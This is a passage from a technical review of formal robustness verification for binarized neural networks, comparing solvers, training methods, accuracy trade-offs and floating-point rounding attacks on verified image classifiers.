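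Xu and Singh's own method, CACTUS, raised the 8-bit result at 8/255 to 28.81%. It trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights, which simulate rounding errors. To keep the intervals narrow, it uses an attack to find an image with high error and bounds the error only in a small box around that image. Because training again depends on an attack, it can miss an image with higher error elsewhere in the original box. The final test uses a separate verifier, so a weak attack during training would lower the certified accuracy instead of inflating it.

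A limited search found no method that trains BNNs on interval bounds for their final scores. The formulas for interval bound propagation (IBP) would carry over, because the sign function also preserves order. But a binarized neuron outputs only −1 or +1, so even slight instability widens its range to the full interval between them. In a dense network, these wide ranges would quickly make the next layer unstable too. This may be less of a problem in sparse networks, where each neuron has few inputs, so IBP could work better with BinMask.

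CACTUS would be difficult to apply directly to binarized networks. Rounding a weight between −1 and 1 to whichever is nearer can change it by up to 1, whereas Xu and Singh trained against changes of at most 0.25. When they raised that limit to 1 on CIFAR10, natural accuracy fell from 51.27% to 21.25% even before quantization.

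## How much of the speed comes from training and how much from the solver

EEV's published verification times depend on both solver-friendly training and MiniSatCS. Jia and Rinard also ran other solvers on some of their networks, so we can see the effect of changing either the solver or the network while the other stays fixed.

### How MiniSatCS handles a neuron

MiniSatCS extends MiniSat 2.2, a small and highly optimized SAT solver. MiniSat accepts only clauses, so a verifier first has to translate every neuron, usually with a sequential counter. MiniSatCS instead keeps the neuron's constraint whole, in the form

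y is true exactly when at most b of the literals l₁ to lₙ are true.

For each constraint, it counts the literals known to be true (T) and those known to be false (F). When a variable receives a value, the solver updates only the constraints that contain it, and then applies two rules:

- Infer the output: y is false if T is greater than b, and true if F is at least n − b.
- Infer the remaining inputs: if y is true and T = b, all undecided literals are false. If y is false and F = n − b − 1, all undecided literals are true.

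Suppose a neuron's output y is true exactly when at most 2 of the 5 literals l₁ to l₅ are true. The solver has set l₁ and l₂ to true, so T = 2 and F = 0. It can't yet infer y, which depends on the other three literals. If another constraint now makes y true, l₃, l₄ and l₅ must all be false, and the solver sets them at once. If l₃ becomes true instead, T rises to 3 and y must be false.

The solver can also start from a false output, which requires at least three literals to be true. Once l₄ and l₅ are false, F = 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the solver sets l₁, l₂ and l₃ to true. A sequential counter would allow the same deductions but would need about ten auxiliary variables and 40 clauses for this one neuron.

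Clause learning still works, because the solver can explain each deduction with an ordinary clause. In the first case, l₃ is false because y, l₁ and l₂ are true, and the explanation is (not y or not l₁ or not l₂ or not l₃).

Jia and Rinard also changed how the solver picks trial values. MiniSat normally reuses a variable's last value, but MiniSatCS chooses at random, which they found faster on BNNs. They don't say whether they ran plain MiniSat with the same setting, so the counters may not explain the whole speed difference between the two solvers.

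### The same solver on different networks

Jia and Rinard compared MiniSatCS with three other solvers. They gave MiniSat the sequential counter encoding. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, translates counting constraints into sorting circuits as needed. RoundingSat is a pseudo-Boolean solver, so it works directly with inequalities over bits.

The table shows how replacing ternary quantization with BinMask, which learns separately which weights to keep, affected each solver. Both networks are undefended conv-small networks for CIFAR10, with similar accuracy and shares of zero weights. Medians are in brackets.

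| Solver | Ternary, mean time (s) | BinMask, mean time (s) | Speedup of the mean | Speedup of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat | 327.303 (50.036) | 3.981 (3.577) | 82 | 14 |
| Z3 | 411.638 (117.604) | 0.590 (0.376) | 698 | 313 |
| RoundingSat | 0.361 (0.098) | 0.081 (0.077) | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| MiniSatCS | 0.267 (0.006) | 0.003 (0.003) | 89 | 2 |

All four solvers were faster on the BinMask network. MiniSat and Z3 reached the one-hour limit on a few queries on the ternary network, so their mean speedups would be larger without the limit. RoundingSat gained the least, but it was already fast on the ternary network.

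Cardinality bound decay (CBD), the training penalty on high bounds, also helps all four solvers. Jia and Rinard tried the three solvers other than MiniSatCS on the adversarially trained conv-large network for CIFAR10, the easiest of the conv-large networks trained with BinMask alone. MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 exceeded an hour on every image, while RoundingSat averaged 301 seconds. On the network trained with both BinMask and CBD, MiniSat averaged 0.224 seconds, Z3 0.768 and RoundingSat 0.218. MiniSatCS's time fell from 206 to 0.009 seconds. These gains came with a large loss of natural accuracy, unlike the gains from BinMask on conv-small.

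### The same network with different solvers

The next table lists mean solving times in seconds for every convolutional network on which Jia and Rinard ran all four solvers.

| Network and dataset | Training | MiniSatCS | MiniSat | Z3 | RoundingSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST | undefended, BinMask | 0.002 | 2.249 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
| conv-small, MNIST | adversarial, BinMask | 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
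| conv-small, CIFAR10 | undefended, ternary | 0.267 | 327.303 | 411.638 | 0.361 |
| conv-small, CIFAR10 | undefended, BinMask | 0.003 | 3.981 | 0.590 | 0.081 |
| conv-small, CIFAR10 | adversarial, BinMask | 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| conv-large, MNIST | undefended, BinMask + CBD | 0.664 | 225.861 | 146.567 | 33.922 |
| conv-large, MNIST | adversarial, ternary + CBD | 0.034 | 173.877 | 2.093 | 2.941 |
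| conv-large, MNIST | adversarial, BinMask + CBD | 0.005 | 0.242 | 0.530 | 0.088 |
| conv-large, CIFAR10 | undefended, BinMask + CBD | 1.415 | 168.079 | 3,515.386 | 19.162 |
| conv-large, CIFAR10 | adversarial, BinMask + CBD | 0.009 | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.218 |

MiniSatCS is the fastest solver in every row. On the undefended conv-large network for MNIST, it is 340 times faster than MiniSat, 221 times faster than Z3 and 51 times faster than RoundingSat.

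The solver's speedup over MiniSat depends heavily on the network, ranging from 25 to about 5,100 times. Jia and Rinard claim in their introduction that native constraints make verification more than 100 times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver. This holds for six of the ten networks. The other four are adversarially trained and also use BinMask, and even MiniSat needs at most a quarter of a second on them. The paper also reports an average speedup of 40 times over all other solvers without saying how it was calculated. A plain mean of the ratios in its tables is roughly ten times larger, so a single average is not very informative here.

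The ranking of the other solvers also changes from network to network. RoundingSat is usually second, but Z3 beats it on the adversarially trained ternary network with CBD. On the undefended conv-large network for CIFAR10, Z3 reached the one-hour limit on 92% of the images, while MiniSat finished all of them.

A more compact encoding doesn't reliably close MiniSat's gap to MiniSatCS. Jia and Rinard tried cardinality networks, whose size grows with n·(log b)² instead of n·b, on two adversarially trained MNIST networks. With this encoding, MiniSat's average time fell from 0.060 to 0.034 seconds on conv-small but rose from 0.242 to 0.388 seconds on conv-large. Jia and Rinard attribute the mixed result to the low bounds b in their networks. Replacing b with (log₂ b)² reduces the factor from 392 to about 74 when b is 392, but only from 3 to about 2.5 when b is 3.

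### Which contributes more

We can compare the two contributions by starting with a less solver-friendly network and plain MiniSat, then improving only the network or only the solver. In the table below, "solver only" means MiniSatCS on the less friendly network, and "training only" means MiniSat on the friendlier one. The training change is from ternary weights to BinMask for conv-small, and from BinMask alone to BinMask with CBD for conv-large. Times are means in seconds, with medians in brackets.

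| Network and dataset | Solver only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST, undefended | 756.288 (4.281) | 2.249 (1.142) | 0.002 (0.002) |
| conv-small, CIFAR10, undefended | 0.267 (0.006) | 3.981 (3.577) | 0.003 (0.003) |
| conv-large, MNIST, undefended | 2,595 (3,600) | 225.861 (18.761) | 0.664 (0.028) |
| conv-large, MNIST, adversarial | 2,443 (3,600) | 0.242 (0.045) | 0.005 (0.005) |
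| conv-large, CIFAR10, undefended | 300.404 (3.201) | 168.079 (69.471) | 1.415 (0.048) |
| conv-large, CIFAR10, adversarial | 206.037 (0.052) | 0.224 (0.267) | 0.009 (0.011) |

Changing the training reduces mean verification time more than changing the solver does in five of the six cases. Changing the training also reduces the median more on MNIST, but changing the solver reduces it more on CIFAR10. The mean and median give different results on CIFAR10 because a few very slow images dominate the means, and better training eliminates these slow cases.

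The full speedup requires both the new training and the new solver. On the undefended conv-small network for CIFAR10, the mean time falls from 327 seconds with neither change to 0.003 seconds with both, a factor of about 100,000. Training accounts for a factor of 82 with MiniSat and 89 with MiniSatCS, and the solver accounts for the rest, so the order of the two changes hardly matters. The order matters a great deal when the starting solver is Z3, because switching to MiniSatCS gives a speedup of about 1,500 on the ternary network but only about 200 on the BinMask network.

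These comparisons are more reliable for large effects than for exact ratios, because each one uses 40 test images and one trained network per setting, and the random trial values in MiniSatCS add some variation. The comparisons between solvers on the same network are the most reliable, since all the solvers received the same queries.

Once both improvements are in place, solving is no longer the slow part. For the final conv-large network for MNIST at ε = 0.3, building the formula takes 0.114 seconds and solving it takes 0.004 seconds, so an instantaneous solver would shorten the total by only about 3%.

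Much of EEV's speed advantage over real-valued networks also comes from building the problem faster. Jia and Rinard report total times that are shorter by a factor of 338 to 2,441 than those Xiao and colleagues published for ReLU networks with the same layouts. Building the problem took 61% to almost 100% of the average time for the ReLU networks, because their verifier estimates the range of every hidden neuron for each new image. EEV needs one pass over the weights and can reuse the result. This part of the gain comes from binarization and the encoding, whichever SAT solver is used.

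### The objection from pseudo-Boolean solving

One reviewer of Jia and Rinard's NeurIPS submission objected that existing solvers, including some extensions of MiniSat, could already handle cardinality constraints without auxiliary variables. The submission compared MiniSatCS only with sequential counters and Z3, and the reviewer considered it not ready for publication.

A pseudo-Boolean solver needs just two inequalities for a neuron. If y is true exactly when at least 2 of l₁, l₂ and l₃ are true, they are

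l₁ + l₂ + l₃ ≥ 2y and l₁ + l₂ + l₃ ≤ 1 + 2y.

When y = 1, the first constraint requires at least two true literals and the second allows all three. When y = 0, the first requires nothing and the second allows at most one true literal.

Jia and Rinard responded with further experiments. The reviewer asked them to add these results to the paper and to withdraw their claim that they were the first to handle such constraints natively. The published paper includes RoundingSat and cardinality networks as baselines. Another reviewer agreed that alternatives existed but still supported the paper because it applied the idea to BNN verification.

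The new results partly support the objection. On the ternary conv-small network for CIFAR10, RoundingSat is about 900 times faster than MiniSat on average, and MiniSatCS is only 1.35 times faster than RoundingSat. On two conv-large networks trained without CBD, MiniSatCS is also at most about twice as fast as RoundingSat in mean time, although the gap might be larger without the one-hour limit. Most of MiniSatCS's gain on such networks may therefore come from avoiding the translation into clauses, which an existing solver could also do.

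MiniSatCS is still clearly faster on typical images. Its median times on those three networks are 10 to 25 times shorter than RoundingSat's. On the nine other convolutional networks, its mean times are 14 to 86 times shorter. Some of this gap may be fixed overhead, because RoundingSat averages at least 0.02 seconds on even the easiest of the nine.

A third reviewer asked whether an ordinary solver could be nearly as fast if it assigned the variables of each constraint in order. The published paper doesn't test this.

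### Solvers with proofs that can be checked

If a solver finds an adversarial image, anyone can check it by running the network, but if it reports that none exists, the user has to trust the solver unless it also provides a proof. Ordinary SAT solvers write proofs that a separate program can check, though the standard proof formats allow only reasoning with clauses. MiniSatCS doesn't produce proofs.

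Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added whole BNN constraints to CryptoMiniSat, a more modern solver than MiniSat, and extended its proof format to cover them. For example, suppose a constraint makes y true exactly when at least 2 of x₁, (not x₂) and x₃ are true, and y is known to be false. Then x₁ and x₃ can't both be true. The solver records the clause (not x₁ or not x₃) in the proof, along with the constraint it came from. A formally verified checker then counts the literals and confirms the step.

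The new solver uses counters much like those in MiniSatCS but gives shorter explanations. Suppose a neuron switches on when at least k of its inputs are true. If its output is set to false while k or more inputs are true, any k of those true inputs are enough to explain the conflict, but MiniSatCS includes all of them. A shorter clause rules out more assignments, so the solver can skip more of the later search.

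In a 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues tested their solver on 960 robustness queries from 2019 work by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, whose largest network had about 50,000 parameters. The networks were probably not trained to be sparse, because Yang and colleagues define the weights as −1 or +1, with no zeros, and mention sparsity only as a technique from other papers. They don't describe how the networks were trained.

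When not producing proofs, MiniSatCS and the new solver both answered all 960 queries within the 500-second limit. MiniSatCS averaged about 3 seconds per query and took at most 309, while the new solver averaged about 1 second and took at most 75. Small networks can evidently be verified without sparse training if the solver handles their constraints directly. Neither paper tests such a solver on a dense version of the 623,000-weight network, for which Glucose decided no queries, so we don't know whether this holds for networks that large.

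For certified verification, Yang and colleagues used the 125 queries that have no adversarial input. They compared their solver with RoundingSat and with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that works on clauses.

| Solver | Queries solved | Queries solved and proof checked |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat with BNN constraints | 125 | 124 |

On the queries that both solvers finished, the new solver was 26 times faster than CaDiCaL but only three times faster than RoundingSat. With proof checking included, it was 9 times faster than CaDiCaL and 18 times faster than RoundingSat, so RoundingSat's main weakness was that its proofs were slow to check. Its small disadvantage in solving resembles Jia and Rinard's result for the ternary conv-small network, although the two tests used different networks and settings.

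Checking the proofs also exposed an error in the new solver. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the signs of the neuron's literals but did not update the records it uses to find which counter to change, so it made wrong deductions. Yang and colleagues say that this bug would have been hard to find through ordinary testing. Jia and Rinard's results have no comparable check, but all the solvers they ran on a given convolutional network verified the same share of images as robust, which makes a serious error in MiniSatCS less likely.

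The same approach speeds up ApproxMC, the program for approximately counting adversarial inputs. With native BNN constraints, Yang and colleagues obtained and checked counts for 827 of the 960 queries (86%), compared with 41 (4%) for the clause-based version. The settings required each count to have at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

On the queries that both versions finished and checked, the native version was 218 times faster. Most of this speedup probably comes from the size of the certificates, which must list a value for every auxiliary variable in the clause encoding. Without certificates, the gain was much smaller. The native counter finished 868 queries within 5,000 seconds, compared with 770 for ordinary ApproxMC and 816 for a version based on pseudo-Boolean constraints.

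Yang and colleagues did not test their solver or counter on networks trained with BinMask or CBD. Their solver might add little to verification speed on those networks, since building the formula already takes longer than solving it. Counting could gain more because it requires many solver calls.

### Integer programming and Ising machines

Integer programming solvers look for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, applied them to nine fully connected MNIST networks, which they trained conventionally and describe as dense. Here ε limits the total change across all pixels, so an attacker with ε = 4 can turn four black pixels white. With about an hour per query, the existing formulation verified images up to an average ε of 7.2 on the smallest network but only 0.6 on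 the largest, which has the same layers as the 623,000-weight network. Their own method reached 7.2 on the smallest and 3.9 on the largest. Larger networks may also be less robust, but the gap between the methods shows that solving time limited the existing formulation's result on the largest network.

Stable neurons also speed up verification by integer programming. When Kim and Luedtke fixed the outputs of neurons that no permitted perturbation could switch, the average verification time fell from 212 to 41 seconds, and the average number of branches in the search fell from about 9,200 to 78. They didn't compare dense networks with sparse ones.

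An Ising machine is hardware that searches for low-energy arrangements of two-valued elements called spins. Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, used a simulated machine to seek adversarial images for networks with two classes and at most seven hidden neurons. Enlarging the images from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 pixels raised the number of spins from 183 to 1,066 and the number of constraints from over 4,000 to almost 500,000. The design stores a number for every pair of spins, so zero weights would save memory only if they reduced the number of spins. Vadlamani and colleagues project a 178-fold speedup over simulated annealing, a random search method, run on an ordinary processor. They don't compare the machine with a SAT solver. The machine also can't prove that a network is robust, because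 a failed search doesn't rule out an adversarial image.

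## What accuracy and robustness are given up

Comparing EEV's BNNs with real-valued networks that have the same layers shows how much accuracy and robustness they give up for faster verification. Jia and Rinard took their figures for the real-valued networks from Xiao and colleagues, who trained ReLU versions of conv-small and conv-large against PGD, with penalties that encouraged sparsity and stable neurons. Xiao and colleagues then verified these networks with MIPVerify, an exact verifier that uses integer programming.

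Each table cell lists the BNN first and the real-valued network second. The times are averages per image and include building and solving the problem. Both groups stopped a query after 120 seconds of solving.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Total time (s) | Natural accuracy (%) | Verifiable accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | conv-small | 0.016 / 5.5 | 97.44 / 98.68 | 89.29 / 94.33 | 0 / 0.05 |
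| MNIST | 0.1 | conv-large | 0.112 / 157 | 97.46 / 98.95 | 91.68 / 95.6 | 0 / 0 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | conv-small | 0.015 / 7.1 | 94.31 / 97.33 | 66.42 / 80.68 | 0 / 1.02 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | conv-large | 0.118 / 204 | 96.36 / 97.54 | 77.59 / 59.6 | 0 / 24.1 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | conv-small | 0.027 / 66 | 46.58 / 61.12 | 26.13 / 45.93 | 0 / 1.86 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | conv-large | 0.175 / 366 | 47.35 / 61.41 | 30.49 / 41.4 | 0 / 9.6 |
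| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | conv-small | 0.033 / 61 | 37.75 / 40.45 | 18.93 / 20.27 | 0 / 2.47 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | conv-large | 0.178 / 422 | 35.00 / 42.81 | 22.55 / 19.8 | 0 / 5.4 |

Jia and Rinard claim that EEV is 338 to 2,441 times faster in total time. Both extremes come from conv-small, the lower on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and the higher on CIFAR10 at ε = 2/255. Building the problem takes 94–98% of the total time for the BNNs and most of it for the real-valued networks. Solving times alone differ by a factor of 109 to 15,897.

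The real-valued networks had long building times partly because Xiao and colleagues chose to compute each neuron's range by linear programming, which is slower than interval arithmetic but gives the solver an easier problem. The two groups also used different computers, so the exact ratios mean little, but the difference is large enough to matter in practice. At the average speeds for conv-large on CIFAR10 at 8/255, checking all 10,000 test images one after another would take half an hour for the BNN and seven weeks for the real-valued network. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested their large networks on only the first 1,000 images.

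### How comparable the verifiable accuracies are

Jia and Rinard describe the verifiable accuracy of their BNNs as "comparable" to that of real-valued networks in most cases. The real-valued network has higher verifiable accuracy in six of the eight pairs, by 1.3 to 19.8 percentage points. The BNN has higher verifiable accuracy in the other two, both with conv-large, where many of the real-valued queries timed out.

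Verifiable accuracy includes only finished proofs, so every timeout counts as a failure even if the network is robust at that image. Xiao and colleagues also report an upper limit, the share of images for which the verifier found no adversarial example. The true figure for the images they tested lies between the two. The table compares these ranges with the better of the two BNNs in each setting.

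| Dataset | ε | Best BNN (%) | Real-valued conv-small (%) | Real-valued conv-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.68 | 94.33–94.38 | 95.6 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.59 | 80.68–81.70 | 59.6–83.7 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 30.49 | 45.93–47.79 | 41.4–51.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 22.55 | 20.27–22.74 | 19.8–25.2 |

Counting only completed proofs, the best BNN trails the best real-valued network by 3.9 points on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and by 3.1 points at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR10, it trails by 15.4 points at ε = 2/255 and leads by 2.3 points at ε = 8/255. That lead may come entirely from timeouts. It would disappear if the real-valued conv-large network were robust on just over half of the images that timed out, or if conv-small were robust on about nine tenths.

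The sample of 1,000 images adds further uncertainty. For an accuracy near 20%, the margin of error is about ±2.5 points, nearly as large as the BNN's 2.75-point lead over the real-valued conv-large network.

Calling BNNs and real-valued networks "comparable" is fair for CIFAR10 at 8/255, where both do badly. It overstates the BNN's results on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where the best BNN lacks a proof for 8.3% of images and the best real-valued network for 4.4%. It is wrong for CIFAR10 at 2/255, where the BNN's verifiable accuracy is a third lower.

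PGD accuracy would overstate the BNNs' robustness. For conv-small on CIFAR10 at 2/255, it exceeds verifiable accuracy by 7.6 points for the BNN, but exceeds true robustness by only 2 to 4 points for the real-valued network. The gap is also wider for the BNN version of conv-small at both MNIST settings, even though Jia and Rinard attacked it with 100 steps and Xiao and colleagues attacked the real-valued version with only 40.

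The BNN has lower natural accuracy in all eight pairs, by 1 to 3 points on MNIST, 14 points on CIFAR10 at 2/255, and 3 to 8 points on CIFAR10 at 8/255. One reviewer of Jia and Rinard's NeurIPS submission listed this as a weakness.

### Where the losses come from

We can only partly separate the losses from binarization, sparsity and adversarial training, because Jia and Rinard published neither a dense BNN nor a real-valued network trained by their own procedure. Ideally, we would train one architecture several times and change only one of these factors each time.

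The clearest evidence that binarization lowers accuracy comes from conv-small on CIFAR10. Without adversarial training, the BNN classifies 55.22% of the test images correctly. Xiao and colleagues trained two sparse real-valued versions adversarially at 2/255. One reaches 64.64%, and the other, trained with an added penalty on unstable neurons, reaches 61.12%. Adversarial training usually lowers natural accuracy, so the gap of six to nine points probably underestimates what the BNN loses through one-bit weights and activations, coarse inputs and its own form of sparsity. The comparison can't separate the effects of these three.

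Sparsity probably accounts for little of the accuracy lost on MNIST. In the fully connected networks of Narodytska and colleagues, setting 95% of the weights to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Xiao and colleagues added an L1 penalty and removed tiny weights in a real-valued conv-small network at ε = 0.1, which lowered natural accuracy from 99.17% to 98.99%. The share of images that the verifier could prove robust rose from 19% to 89%, even though the time limit was cut from one hour to two minutes, but the 19% figure comes from only 100 images. No similar comparison exists for their CIFAR10 networks, where sparsity might reduce accuracy more.

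For conv-large, we can compare the natural accuracy lost to low cardinality bounds with that lost to adversarial training. The table gives the natural accuracy of networks trained with BinMask, with and without cardinality bound decay (CBD). Adversarial training used ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR10.

| Dataset | Training | Without CBD (%) | With CBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefended | 98.94 | 96.88 |
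| MNIST | adversarial | 98.88 | 96.26 |
| CIFAR10 | undefended | 67.46 | 63.18 |
| CIFAR10 | adversarial | 53.91 | 38.75 |

On MNIST, CBD lowers accuracy by two to three points and adversarial training lowers it by less than one. On CIFAR10, each lowers accuracy more when the other is also used. CBD lowers it by 4 points without adversarial training and by 15 with it, while adversarial training lowers it by 14 points without CBD and by 24 with it. We therefore can't divide the total loss of 29 points between them. The strength of the CBD penalty may also differ between the rows.

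CBD made the CIFAR10 network more robust as well as faster to verify, so the 15-point loss in accuracy can't be attributed to faster verification alone. Some of that loss may be necessary to make a network of this kind robust, whether or not anyone verifies it.

Solver-friendly training lowers the accuracy of real-valued networks too. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, the stability penalty lowered conv-small's natural accuracy by ten points, to 40.45%. The BNN version reached 37.75%, which is 2.7 points below the real-valued network with the penalty and 13 points below the one without it. In this setting, most of the accuracy gap between the BNN and an ordinary robust network also appears when a real-valued network is made easy to verify.

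### Using an ensemble to regain robustness

Fast verification makes it possible to check systems more complicated than a single network, some of which are more robust. Jia and Rinard combined their conv-small and conv-large networks for MNIST into an ensemble that gives no answer when the two disagree. An attack succeeds only if it makes both networks choose the same wrong class. For each network, the formula has a variable for each pair of classes that records which one scores higher. A few clauses require both networks to choose the same wrong class.

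At ε = 0.3, an attack could succeed on 22.41% of the images against conv-large alone and on 17.21% against the ensemble. Solving took 0.003 seconds on average. Natural accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%, because the ensemble refuses some images that conv-large classifies correctly. An attacker can also cause refusals, and the success rate doesn't include them. The ensemble therefore suits systems in which a refusal is much less harmful than a wrong answer.

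Jia and Rinard argue that such a query would be hard to express efficiently for real-valued networks. The NeurIPS reviewer who criticized the accuracy doubted this and cited earlier work that combined several linear conditions in the same logical form.

### Stronger real-valued baselines

The networks of Xiao and colleagues were not the most robust real-valued networks, even in 2018. Their own paper lists higher results from incomplete verifiers, used on networks trained specifically for them:

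| Dataset | ε | Best BNN in EEV (%) | Best certified accuracy listed for 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.68 | 96.6 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.59 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 30.49 | 53.89 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 22.55 | 35.2 |

Matthew Mirman and colleagues obtained three of the four certified results, using only 500 test images. Their 35.2% is for a perturbation of 7.65/255, slightly smaller than 8/255. Eric Wong and colleagues obtained the fourth, 53.89%. Their result at 8/255 was 21.78%, just below EEV's. Certified accuracy counts only images for which robustness has been proved, so apart from rounding errors, it can understate robustness but not overstate it.

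Xu and Singh's newer 8-bit networks score 56.90% and 28.81% in the two CIFAR10 settings, also beating EEV's BNNs in both. So an engineer who mainly wants to prove many CIFAR10 images robust has better options than the BNNs of 2020.

Certified training also weakens the case for using BNNs because they are fast to verify. Interval bounds take only about as much arithmetic as a few ordinary classifications, so a network trained to have tight bounds can be certified quickly on many images. EEV's speedup is over an exact verifier, not over interval bounds. A BNN still has an advantage when the user needs a definite answer for every image, or a counterexample to use in training.

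Exact verifiers have also changed since MIPVerify, which ran on ordinary processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning tool, α-β-CROWN, which uses a graphics processor to compute linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds in each one.

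The competition included real-valued networks much deeper than conv-large, with 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, trained to recognize 100 kinds of object. Some proofs at this scale are easy, because a simple bounding method could verify some of the images. The organizers removed those images before the test.

The ratio of 338 to 2,441 can't be applied to α-β-CROWN, because the two systems have not been timed on the same layouts in any of the work described here. The competition's 2025 scores don't provide a speed comparison either, because it gave no points for speed beyond meeting the time limit. α-β-CROWN isn't always fast. It averaged 96 seconds per MNIST image in the comparison by Benamira and colleagues, although that was on networks different from both EEV's and Xiao's.

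### Rounding errors in verified networks

Besides speed, BNNs have the advantage that they can avoid verification errors caused by rounding. Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. A verifier that reasons about ideal real numbers, or rounds differently from the deployed program, can therefore prove something false about that program.

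Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack. They trained real-valued conv-small networks with the method of Xiao and colleagues and verified them with MIPVerify. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier still calls it robust but would no longer do so if the brightness factor fell by another 0.0000001.
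2. Use the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brings a wrong class closest to winning.
3. Make tiny random changes to that perturbed image, keeping those that help, until rounding errors in the deployed program tip the result to the wrong class.

They tried the attack on 32 images from each dataset, using five programs that compute convolutions, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10. Every program was fooled at least once on each dataset. The attack succeeded most often, in half of 64 cases, on a program that used the Winograd algorithm, a fast method of convolution with larger rounding errors.

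Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image so that the wrong class almost won, which is rare for ordinary test images. These numbers therefore don't mean that a quarter of published robustness proofs are false, and verifiable accuracy on a test set is probably almost unaffected. The danger is that an attacker who can choose the input needs only one false proof.

Leaving a safety margin, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 but claiming robustness only at 0.09999, makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Incomplete verifiers often have such a margin already because their bounds are loose. CROWN, an incomplete verifier that α-β-CROWN builds on, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make it wrongly report robustness when they could design the network's layers and weights.

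The hidden layers of a BNN avoid rounding errors in their sums because a computer can add whole numbers exactly in any order. For the proof to apply, the device has to use the same whole-number bounds as the formula. If it recomputes batch normalization with rounded real numbers, a neuron whose threshold is very close to a whole number could behave differently from the formula. The device also has to round pixel values to levels in the way the formula assumes.

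Some verifiers for real-valued networks now account for rounding too. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, has bounds that its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warn that such a guarantee can depend on how the deployed program performs its calculations, so a faster convolution method could invalidate it. BNNs avoid most of this dependence, but they are no longer the only networks with exact guarantees.

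### Traffic signs

Most BNN verification uses small images of digits, clothing or common objects. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) presents a harder test that uses photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. Its three BNNs have 905,000 to 1.8 million parameters and take colour images of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

The largest network classifies 96.45% of the German test images correctly. It takes up 226 kilobytes, compared with about 6,900 for a version with 32-bit weights. Its architecture came from *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), which compared designs by accuracy, model size and number of parameters, but not by how hard the formula is to solve.

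The networks lack most of the properties that make EEV's BNNs easy to verify. They have no zero weights, and the first layer receives the original pixel values because binarizing them sharply reduced accuracy. In two of the networks, batch normalization passes real numbers between blocks. The third has only binary parameters but reaches just 81.54% accuracy. Its smaller input images may explain part of the gap.

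Postovan and Erașcu chose three images per network and five perturbation sizes, from 1 to 15 grey levels, for the competition described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). These choices gave 45 queries, each with an eight-minute limit. Four of the seven tools produced results. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

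| Tool | Proved robust | Adversarial image found | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 | 30 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 | −80 |
| α-β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 | −60 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 | −290 |

The absence of proofs is weak evidence that proofs are impossible at this scale, because the networks may not have been robust. Postovan and Erașcu don't mention training them adversarially, and if all 39 of α-β-CROWN's counterexamples were valid, at most six queries could have been robust. At least three of the nine queries with a perturbation of one grey level would then have had an adversarial image. The penalties are more worrying, because every tool gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Postovan and Erașcu were still investigating why when they published the results.

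The same networks returned in the 2025 competition, but fewer than half of the participants voted to include them in its main track. Of the seven tools, only α-β-CROWN and PyRAT are listed as having attempted them. Marabou, the only tool with a positive score on them in 2023, did not take part. All of these tools were built for general networks, so the results don't yet show how well a solver like MiniSatCS would do on a traffic-sign BNN trained to be sparse.

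### The scalability objection

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that Jia and Rinard had tested EEV only on small problems such as CIFAR10, which left open whether it would scale. After they replied, the reviewer added that Jia and Rinard had acknowledged the issue but offered no way to reduce the complexity. The largest network in the published paper is conv-large.

The conv-large network for MNIST has about 1.97 million weights, but only about 256,000 of them are nonzero in the version trained at ε = 0.3. The largest traffic-sign network is slightly smaller overall, with 1.78 million parameters, but has about seven times as many nonzero weights. EEV's results therefore show that a large network can be easy to verify when most of its weights are zero, but not how many nonzero weights a harder task would need.

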